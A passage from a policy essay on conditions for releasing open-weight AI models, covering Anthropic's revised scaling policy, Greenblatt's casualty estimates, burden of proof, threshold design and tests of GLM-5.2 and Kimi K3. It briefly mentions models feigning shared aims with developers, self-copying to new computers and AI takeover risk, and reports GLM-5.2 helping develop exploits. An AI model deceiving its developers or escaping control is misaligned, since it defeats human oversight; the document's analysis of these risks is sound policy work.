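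An if-then commitment does not by itself oblige anyone to accept a release. An advocate who says "if a model crosses the tripwire, nobody may release it" could oppose a model that has not crossed it without breaking that commitment. Karnofsky clearly meant to leave such models alone, since he wrote that the commitment would reduce risk without affecting them. But Marks included permission to release in his rule, under which a developer is free to release a model once the necessary defences exist. Open-weight developers who want to hold an advocate to accepting releases should ask for that explicit permission.

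### When the tests give no clear answer

Anthropic had organised its safety policy around if-then commitments since September 2023, but by 2026 it had found the "if" part harder to apply than it expected. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in assessing biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

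Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the danger was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

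The argument that the endorsement binds advocates is weaker if they haven't settled who has the burden of proof. If they accept models because tests show no serious added risk, they lose that reason once quick tests can no longer rule the risk out, perhaps long before a model can hurt anyone. If they oppose only models that somebody has shown to be dangerous, they may have to accept every model that falls between those two points. Advocates on both sides can say that they follow the evidence and still disagree about each release in that range.

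People who are willing to put numbers on their beliefs can still change them in response to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how forecasters responded to a randomised trial, run by the research group Active Site in mid-2025, of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. After seeing the results, most slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. After they had also seen one another's forecasts, their estimates fell within a notably narrower range. They also said in advance that if a later trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would associate that with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. An advocate could make the same kind of statement about open weights.

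### Who would enforce it?

Even an advocate with a clear rule could break it. Anthropic's policy is a useful test because the company had written its commitments in detail. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its plans became public goals "rather than being hard commitments". The company cited ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and protections that no company could achieve by itself.

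Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He wrote that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought and could oblige a company to do something that was no longer good for safety. He also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had said to "absolutely hold Anthropic accountable" to the policy. One reader called Karnofsky's comments on the subject consistent over time, but another disputed this, citing his 2024 paper. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the revision as a matter of trust. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, although frequent revisions do not necessarily make the policy weaker.

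Anthropic did keep the commitment it was able to meet, introducing the stronger protections in 2025. Karnofsky believes that it would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy. He expected companies to be embarrassed if they fell short of a standard they had set for themselves, though he never expected the commitments to be unbreakable. The angry reaction in 2026 suggests that the risk of embarrassment does put some pressure on companies. In Krabbe's terms, Anthropic treated its commitment as a presumption, which it could withdraw if it gave reasons.

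Open-weight developers should probably expect advocates who endorse their models to keep their word about accepting new releases. An advocate usually gives up less by accepting a release than a company does by pausing, so the advocate has less reason to go back on the commitment. A law would provide a firmer guarantee only if it said that a developer may publish any model that passes a specified test. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, but requiring developers to publish a framework does not oblige anyone to accept a release.

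Some people who fear AI also distrust if-then commitments, because they expect that the promised action will never be taken. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes what a cautious person would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done this or come close, and that nobody paused. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* summed up the plan as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". An advocate who raises the limit as evidence comes in will hear this complaint from allies, which is one sign that the concession is substantive.

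### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

Ryan Greenblatt does not fit the argument's first premise, because he would tolerate open models that he expects to cause deaths. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* in June 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. He estimated that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had it.

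An expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Greenblatt started from COVID, which he said had killed around 30 million people. He thought the open models would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. With exactly 0.1%, the result is

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths a year.

The added chance of another COVID must be about 0.33% to give 100,000 expected deaths, unless some of the pandemics are much worse. Greenblatt does not show how he reaches 100,000, but he says much of the risk comes from rare events with enormous death tolls. For example, an added 0.15% chance of another COVID gives 45,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 550 million people gives another 55,000.

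Greenblatt called his estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, provides a rough check. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average such epidemic killed about 8 million people, which is well below COVID's toll. Greenblatt's figure is therefore at least plausible in size, though the survey question was not specifically about open weights.

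Greenblatt put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million to include the wider economic damage. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large, so he would oppose these models if they did nothing about larger dangers. But he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, through takeover and other causes. Open models help outside researchers work on that problem and make the public more aware of it.

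Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people. Open models would need to lower that expected toll by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of the bioweapon deaths he predicts, or by one part in 1,600 if he had underestimated those deaths tenfold. New evidence about virology would therefore do little to change his conclusion, which depends much more on whether open models reduce the risk of takeover. He acknowledges that they might also speed up general AI research outside the companies, which he thinks is probably bad. Nobody can measure effects this small, so a reader who thinks that outside researchers hardly use large open models could reach the opposite conclusion while accepting all his figures about pandemics.

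Greenblatt lists several things that would change his view. He thinks open release will probably be bad once models can speed up AI research significantly (perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast) or can copy themselves to new computers and keep running there. He is less certain about models that speed up the development of new bioweapons. He would also object to a release that revealed important training methods to rivals who did not have them. He would value open weights less if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or if he trusted governments and companies to handle the larger risks well. If someone found a way to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, he might favour releasing even very capable ones.

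This is a larger concession than accepting harmless models. Greenblatt advises people who share his fears not to ask companies for a policy against releasing models that help amateurs make such weapons, which many safety advocates want. An open-weight developer can quote that advice but cannot cite him as a supporter, because he called such a release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and declined to campaign for it. In return, he expects companies to test their models for this danger and make a serious effort to reduce it, and would find it unacceptable if they did not. He guessed that removing virology from the training data, for instance, might cut the risk to half or a third of what it would otherwise be. He thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

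Greenblatt gives up little by his own values, since he thinks the releases probably do more good than harm, but he does give up an easy public position. He cannot later claim that he thought the models were safe, because he has published his figure. He also cannot easily oppose a release that meets none of his published conditions for opposing one.

### Waiting for a first serious harm

Scott Alexander's reason for not opposing open models now is political, and it would apply to almost any open model until one does serious damage, which he expects to be hacking that costs billions of dollars. Until then, he writes in Astral Codex Ten, advocates may still support good policies that happen to harm open models, as long as they admit the harm.

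He is fairly relaxed about bioterrorism because most bioterrorists have been bad at it. The median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero, and traditional agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person on a large scale. The warning attack he expects could be as small as an anthrax campaign that kills two people instead of one.

A median of zero deaths a year is compatible with Greenblatt's average of 100,000. If there is a 0.33% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, nobody dies of it in most years, but the average is about 100,000 deaths a year. The two writers mainly disagree about whether a small attack would come before a large one. Alexander thinks one probably would, because he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and he adds that the hacking alone would get people's attention.

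Another problem with waiting is that a ban cannot recall published weights. Suppose a developer releases a model in January that doubles a terrorist's chances of carrying out an attack. He spends nine months preparing, and investigators need another three to establish that he used the model. By then, developers have published a year's worth of stronger models, and anyone who wants a copy already has one. Alexander's plan works only if the models in circulation when the government acts are still fairly weak, or if defences improve quickly enough to contain them.

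Alexander's concession is broader than Amodei's. Amodei would test a capable model before release, while Alexander would not spend political capital on stopping it even if he expected it to be dangerous. But a developer can rely on this only until the first disaster, and Alexander does not say how many deaths or how much financial damage would count as one.

He has at least made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong in two ways. If open models become very good at hacking and defenders use them to keep the damage small, he will have been wrong that open weights are unsustainable, an outcome he says would shock him. If the damage is enormous and the government still does nothing, he will have saved his political capital for a ban that never happened.

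## How the terms of the threshold decide how much is given up

Neither Alexander nor Amodei has said exactly where his acceptance of open models ends. Nobody can tell how many models supporters of open release below a threshold have agreed to accept until they specify what the threshold measures, who bears the burden of proof, who decides whether a model has crossed it, and whether it can rise. A strict answer to one of these questions can cancel a generous answer to another. For example, a high threshold does little to help a developer who must prove to an official who dislikes open models that a new one could never hurt anybody.

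### What the threshold measures

The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on the computing power used in training. Developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some paperwork, including the technical documentation that closed developers must keep for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, but they may still publish the weights.

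Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10²⁵ operations, which puts it over the European limit. People have been downloading it since July 2024 without any known catastrophe, but an advocate who endorsed only open models below that limit would exclude it.

A limit on computing power is easy to apply, because the developer knows the figure before anyone else has the model and nobody has to agree on what is dangerous. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the largest training runs. But if it is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, the size of the training run becomes a worse guide every year as algorithms improve. Toner writes that a task that needs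 a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B two years later with about 9.5×10²⁴ operations, which is under the European limit of 10²⁵. The European Commission can change the limit or designate a model that falls below it. But an advocate who has endorsed every model under 10²⁵ operations has already endorsed that model, whatever it can do.

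Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to what people fear. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks they are also easier to justify in law than a rule aimed at openness, since regulators generally care about capability, foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm. But somebody has to choose the tests. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on how AI might help people make biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised tools, such as protein-design tools, and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND looked at language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both found that making a weapon still took considerable expertise, but a regulator who had read only one report might set a very different limit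 depending on which one it was.

China has proposed a limit that also depends on rank. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published draft additions to a list of technologies whose export the state prohibits or restricts. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of three kinds of model: those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, those with at least two trillion parameters, and those that rank in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export. A model needs to meet only one of these conditions, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) points out. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit.

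The draft is not final. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as proposed on 3 December. The draft would not stop most open releases, because it exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic authorisation to developers who want to publish more.

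A rank limit requires a licence for the ten best models, even if they are harmless. If the top forty were dangerous, thirty of them could still leave the country freely. A model can also drop out of the top ten without changing, once enough others overtake it, so the limit only delays its unlicensed export, for a time that depends on how fast competitors improve. China's ministries say they want to prevent loss of control and improper spread. A government may also want to keep its most valuable technology at home, and rank is a better guide to commercial value than to danger.

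Three invented models show how far the measures can diverge, assuming that the tests work.

| Model | Limit of 10²⁶ operations | Limit set by tests for danger | Limit at the world's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge translation model, harmless, ranked 3rd | Restricted | Open | Restricted |
| Small virology model, dangerous, ranked 200th | Open | Restricted | Open |
| Cheaply trained model, dangerously good at hacking, ranked 4th | Open | Restricted | Restricted |

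Someone who fears misuse and endorses every model below the computing limit accepts both dangerous models and rejects the harmless one. The Chinese draft partly guards against this by also limiting particular abilities. Tools that find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they met certain benchmarks, and companies could not export technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure.

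### The burden of proof

Even a good test sometimes gives no clear answer. A regulator can then either allow a model's release unless someone has shown it is dangerous, or block the release unless someone has shown the model is safe.

Suppose developers want to release ten open models. A safety advocate expects six of them to be dangerous, while an open-weight advocate expects one. Assume that the strict rule, which withholds models unless somebody shows they are safe, blocks every dangerous model and half the harmless ones. Assume that the lenient rule allows every harmless model and a fifth of the dangerous ones.

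| Rule | What the safety advocate expects | What the open-weight advocate expects |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold unless shown safe | 2 releases, none dangerous; 8 refusals, 2 of them mistaken | 4.5 releases, none dangerous; 5.5 refusals, 4.5 of them mistaken |
| Release unless shown dangerous | 5.2 releases, 1.2 of them dangerous; 4.8 refusals | 9.2 releases, 0.2 of them dangerous; 0.8 refusals |

The safety advocate may sincerely think the strict rule is fair, because it makes only two mistakes in ten. The open-weight advocate expects it to stop more than half the models, nearly all of them by mistake. If she offers him this rule as a concession, he will probably consider it a very small one.

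Accepting the lenient rule would be a real concession for her. She forecasts that it would lead to the release of two more harmless models and 1.2 more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous release is less than about 1.7 times the benefit of a harmless one (2 ÷ 1.2). He forecasts 4.5 more harmless models and 0.2 more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile unless the harm is more than 22.5 times the benefit. If the true ratio of harm to benefit is 10, they will disagree about the rule even though they weigh harms and benefits in the same way. If it is 100, he should want the strict rule too, despite his optimism.

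They could also spend money on better tests. If testers learned to clear nine in ten harmless models under the strict rule, he would expect 1.9 refusals instead of 5.5, and she would still expect no dangerous releases. An advocate who supports a strict rule and funds research on testing therefore offers open-weight developers more than one who only supports the rule.

Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations has to argue that the model is an exception if it wants to avoid the extra duties. If the model is below that limit, the Commission has to find a reason to impose them.

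In 2024, the US federal government chose to keep allowing the release of open-weight models by default. An executive order of October 2023 had given the Commerce Department 270 days to report on models with widely available weights. While officials worked on the report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that many effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to quantify, and that people who face this uncertainty tend to fall back on their existing priorities. The department's report, published by the NTIA in July 2024, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act on it. Developers could go on releasing models in the meantime, so they benefited from the uncertainty.

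The NTIA looked at marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended earlier that year. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework, they found a low marginal risk from open models that help attackers find software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same models. For fake intimate images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and few promising defences. An advocate who accepts models with no serious marginal risk might therefore have to accept a language model and object to an image generator that is much less capable in general.

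The baseline can also drift. If ten open models are released in turn, and each raises an amateur's chance of making a pathogen by half a percentage point over the model before it, together they add five points. An advocate whose baseline includes every model already available may have to accept all ten. If she instead compares each model with the world before the first, she can object once the total increase passes her threshold. Her allies, and developers who want her endorsement to be worth something, should ask which baseline she means.

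*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues against waiting for proof. They agree that policy needs evidence but argue that governments that require too much of it will systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more research. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and submit to outside assessments.

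Their argument matters for the lenient rule because the estimate of 1.2 dangerous releases depends on testers catching four-fifths of the dangerous models. If nobody has to run tests, nobody will show that a model is dangerous, and all ten will come out. The safety advocate would then expect six dangerous releases. She can support the lenient rule much more easily if developers must test their models and share the results, which is close to what Amodei asked for.

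On the other side, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people may misuse AI but sets a higher bar for unusually intrusive government measures. To show how much such measures can require, it cites nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas copying a file requires no similarly scarce material.

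A safety advocate can answer that a regulator who wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but nobody can recall one that a developer wrongly released. This is a good reason to favor the strict rule for the most dangerous abilities. It is a weaker reason for ordinary models, because a startup that gets its model a year late may already have lost its customers to a rival.

### Who decides

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes the summer 2026 dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it, and who decides when that becomes a security threat. If advocates make that decision themselves, their endorsement commits them to very little, because they can always decide that a new model crosses the line. They give up more if they agree in advance to accept someone else's verdict.

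Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic's caution about Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with DeepSeek's open release of an updated R1, which did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not test knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous in that respect, but DeepSeek did not have to convince anyone else of this before releasing it.

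Mishcon de Reya thinks that testing by capability, with an exemption for smaller developers, is the right structure, but that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. The labs have an obvious conflict of interest, whether they sell closed models or release open ones.

A government could decide instead. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes that the United States outlaw dangerous open models that fail their safety assessments. It argues that criminals who ignored a ban would still need to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. This argument is stronger for Kimi K3, which needs dozens of accelerators, than for a model that runs on a laptop. It doesn't apply to copies that people downloaded before the ban, so the government would have to test models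 before release.

Open-weight developers have reason to fear officials with other aims, such as competing with China, which lay behind July's talk of a crackdown. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include the protections that American law gives to speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. For example, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state which requires a licence to show a film must decide quickly, allow prompt review by a court and bear the burden of proving that the film is unlawful. If courts treated weights the same way, the law would settle both the procedure and the burden of proof in favour of release.

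In China, the state would still decide whether a restricted technology can be made open-source, but it says it will almost always approve. The Ministry of Commerce promised automatic permission for companies that want to do this. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, translates the promise as "immediate approval upon filing". Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

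One part of the system has been in force since 16 October: companies must register exports of the listed technologies and judge for themselves whether a model is on the list. A week later, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed a claim from a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly and completed open releases. That is some evidence that the promise is sincere, though it comes from the government's own media and concerns registration, which is simpler than a licence. Even an approval process that has refused nobody gives the ministry a way to refuse someone later. Developers in China would be relying on the ministry's goodwill, much as developers elsewhere rely on an advocate who has never said how a verdict will be reached.

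### Whether the limit can rise

As AI improves, a fixed limit covers fewer of the models people want to use. An advocate could agree to raise it when defences get better. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent. It sorts measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. A hospital that fears AI-written ransomware, for example, could take its scanners off the internet, patch its software faster or keep backups that let it reopen the next day.

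The camelidAI protocol has such a rising limit, since it lets a developer release a dangerous model once society can withstand it. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its spread to everyone. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and watching more closely for outbreaks. She offers these only as a sketch and says she is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity.

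She prefers this to trying to keep dangerous models from ever spreading, which she thinks would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. To explain why, she imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

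How long an endorsement lasts depends on how fast defences improve compared with open models. This illustration uses two figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Open models lag the best closed ones by about four months, and the best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The rest of the scenario is invented. An advocate accepts open models up to a certain score, and a closed model reaches that score at month 0.

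If the limit is fixed, the best open model reaches it at month 4, and the endorsement covers nothing stronger after that. If better defences raise the limit by 7 points a year from month 0, open models catch up with it at month 8, because they start four months late but improve twice as fast. Both are then 4.7 points above the original limit. After that, each new record-setting model has to wait for the limit to reach its level. A model ready at month 12 is 9.3 points above the original limit, a level the rising limit reaches at month 16, so the developer waits four months. A model ready at month 20 has to wait a year.

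| Rise in the limit per year | The best open model is covered until | Wait for the best open model of month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | No end |
| 7 points | Month 8 | 4 months |
| 10 points | Month 14 | None |
| 14 points or more | Always | None |

Epoch's index does not measure danger. A gain of 14 points might make a model no more useful to a terrorist or much more useful, and nobody measures defences in index points. Defences also tend to improve in jumps, as when a law takes effect or a vaccine reaches pharmacies. The dates in the table are therefore not forecasts, but they show that a developer learns little from an advocate who only promises to raise the limit as defences improve, because the promise could run out in a few months or last indefinitely.

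Toner mentions two ways to lengthen a buffer, and both work in the illustration. One is to slow the spread of a capability for a while. If open models lagged by seven months instead of four, a limit that rises 7 points a year would cover the best of them until month 14 instead of month 8. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that people can start on defences sooner. If they started six months before the closed model arrived, the limit would also cover the best open models until month 14. An advocate who asks developers to wait three months may be able to accept their models for six months longer, if somebody uses the time to build defences.

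The lag can also shrink. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, UK AISI found that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Most of the measures on Toner's list take longer than that. She accepts that buffers may be too short and defences too hard to build, and that a new technique may suddenly make already released models much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, she is not optimistic about humanity's chances.

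She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Alexander is more hopeful about such machines. In Astral Codex Ten he supposes that companies have learned to make closed models safe while open ones remain dangerous. The closed models would then have about six months to warn people and help them prepare, and he expects defence to keep its advantage afterwards. His argument depends on the companies first learning to make their models safe, and he says that nobody currently knows how.

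A limit can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with defences. China's commerce ministry told reporters, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that it would promptly remove technologies from its list of export restrictions once they were no longer advanced. Under such a rule, the limit would rise just as fast if nobody built any defences. That suits a developer who only wants to know when it may publish, but a safety advocate who accepted the rule would give up any say over whether the world was ready.

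Toner has noticed that some people who seem to want a permanent ban will often say, when pressed, that they would only delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. They expect AI to advance so quickly that restrictions would matter only briefly, and many of them worry about AI takeover at least as much as about misuse. An advocate like this who endorses only today's weak models understates what he would concede, because he would accept much stronger ones after a delay.

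### Two proposals that fill in the terms

*Beyond the Binary*, which the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels published in July 2025, proposes opening models in tiers based on their tested abilities. Developers would bear the burden of proof, since the centre wants models opened only when there is credible evidence that their risks can be effectively mitigated. Government institutes such as UK AISI would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields like chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long. The centre does not ask developers to withdraw existing models and expects many of them to count as low-risk.

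Developers could still share a model that is over the limit but useful to science. They might let only vetted researchers download it, as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people experiment with it in a sandbox, a protected environment that withholds the weights. *Beyond the Binary* allows the tiers to change, for instance if better tracing makes it safer to release stronger models. It also admits that some models may never fit into any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

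A biologist at a well-known university would lose little under this plan, but a startup that wants to build a product on a restricted model would lose almost everything, because neither a researcher's licence nor a sandbox lets it serve customers from its own machines. Because the burden of proof is strict, the number of new models that stay unrestricted also depends on how many harmless ones the tests clear. If the tests clear only half of them, as in the example of ten releases, an open-weight advocate would expect most new models to end up in the restricted tiers.

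The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, starts from the opposite worry, that there are too few strong American open models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies release open models only when they choose to, so developers cannot plan around the next one. The leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

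Those labs have also asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models without facing lawsuits for collusion. The institute proposes that any lab claiming this protection should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property. The institute believes that such models can exist but admits that the range meeting all three conditions is narrow.

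Independent evaluators would decide, and a model would have to pass before its release, so the burden of proof is about as strict as the Brussels centre's. The difference is that a lab would owe the public a release. Under most threshold rules, a company that finds its model safe may still keep it private, and an advocate who supports the rule has only agreed not to object. An advocate who supported this trade would be asking for new open models that might otherwise never exist, each of which would have to keep up with its Chinese rivals. That is hard to dismiss as an empty concession, but it still depends on the evaluations. If no model strong enough to compete can pass them, the labs will get their legal protection without releasing the scheduled models, unless Congress also makes the protection lapse when the releases stop.

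## What happened when open models came near the thresholds

Until 2025, advocates who accepted open models only below a threshold rarely had to apply that condition, since few people believed any model had reached a dangerous level. Closed models then began to reach limits their developers had set, and open models were a few months behind.

### The limits that closed models reached

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its limit for help with biological weapons, a level it now calls CB-1. That decision prompted Greenblatt to write *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as "High" in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. In February 2026, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex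 as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks.

All three decisions were precautions, made because the companies could no longer confidently rule out this level of danger, though they had not demonstrated it. OpenAI used a stronger label in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

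OpenAI can sell access to a closed model that reaches its High level if it adds safeguards. Most of those safeguards would stop working once the weights were released, so a safety advocate who applied OpenAI's levels to open models would probably oppose releasing any that reached High.

### How far behind the open models were

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is an average for January to May 2026. Epoch AI compared models on its capabilities index, where the best open models trailed by 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are less certain than the average. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2 (155.4 to 165.8). Because the ranges overlap, a lag calculated from just two models could easily be wrong by months.

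The British institute measured hacking separately. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results on 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could manage to others that call for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February. The researchers also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one exercise, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months comes from these two comparisons.

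AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It trusts the network exercises less than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns against applying the result to other fields such as biology. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Epoch used its own index, so the gap had not necessarily widened since July, but Epoch's figure is a reason to doubt that the gap is steadily closing.

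Closed models reached High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and Critical in September. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would reach High between June and September 2026 and Critical between January and April 2027. These forecasts assume that open developers will repeat whatever the closed ones did. AISI expressly declined to predict this for the large jumps in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. An open developer might also match a closed model in programming and mathematics but leave virology out of the training data.

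| Developer's limit | First closed model treated as reaching it | Open model that matched it in official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 (known biological weapons) | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not measured for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
| OpenAI's High in biology | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Not measured for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
| OpenAI's High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on short tasks only |
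| OpenAI's Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None |

Even GLM-5.2's match with GPT-5.3-Codex does not establish that an open model has reached High, because OpenAI had never established that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it. An advocate who wants proof of safety before a release could reasonably have objected to GLM-5.2 because of this uncertainty, but Dave could not, since he objects only when somebody has shown serious added risk.

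### What testers found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The American institute CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's publicly available weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards taking control of a machine using each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

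CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers gave it exploits to develop without saying they meant harm. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. These results don't show that the model has a dangerous capability, because CAISI measured only whether it complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were right. Confidently giving a would-be terrorist the wrong protocol would probably reduce the danger slightly.

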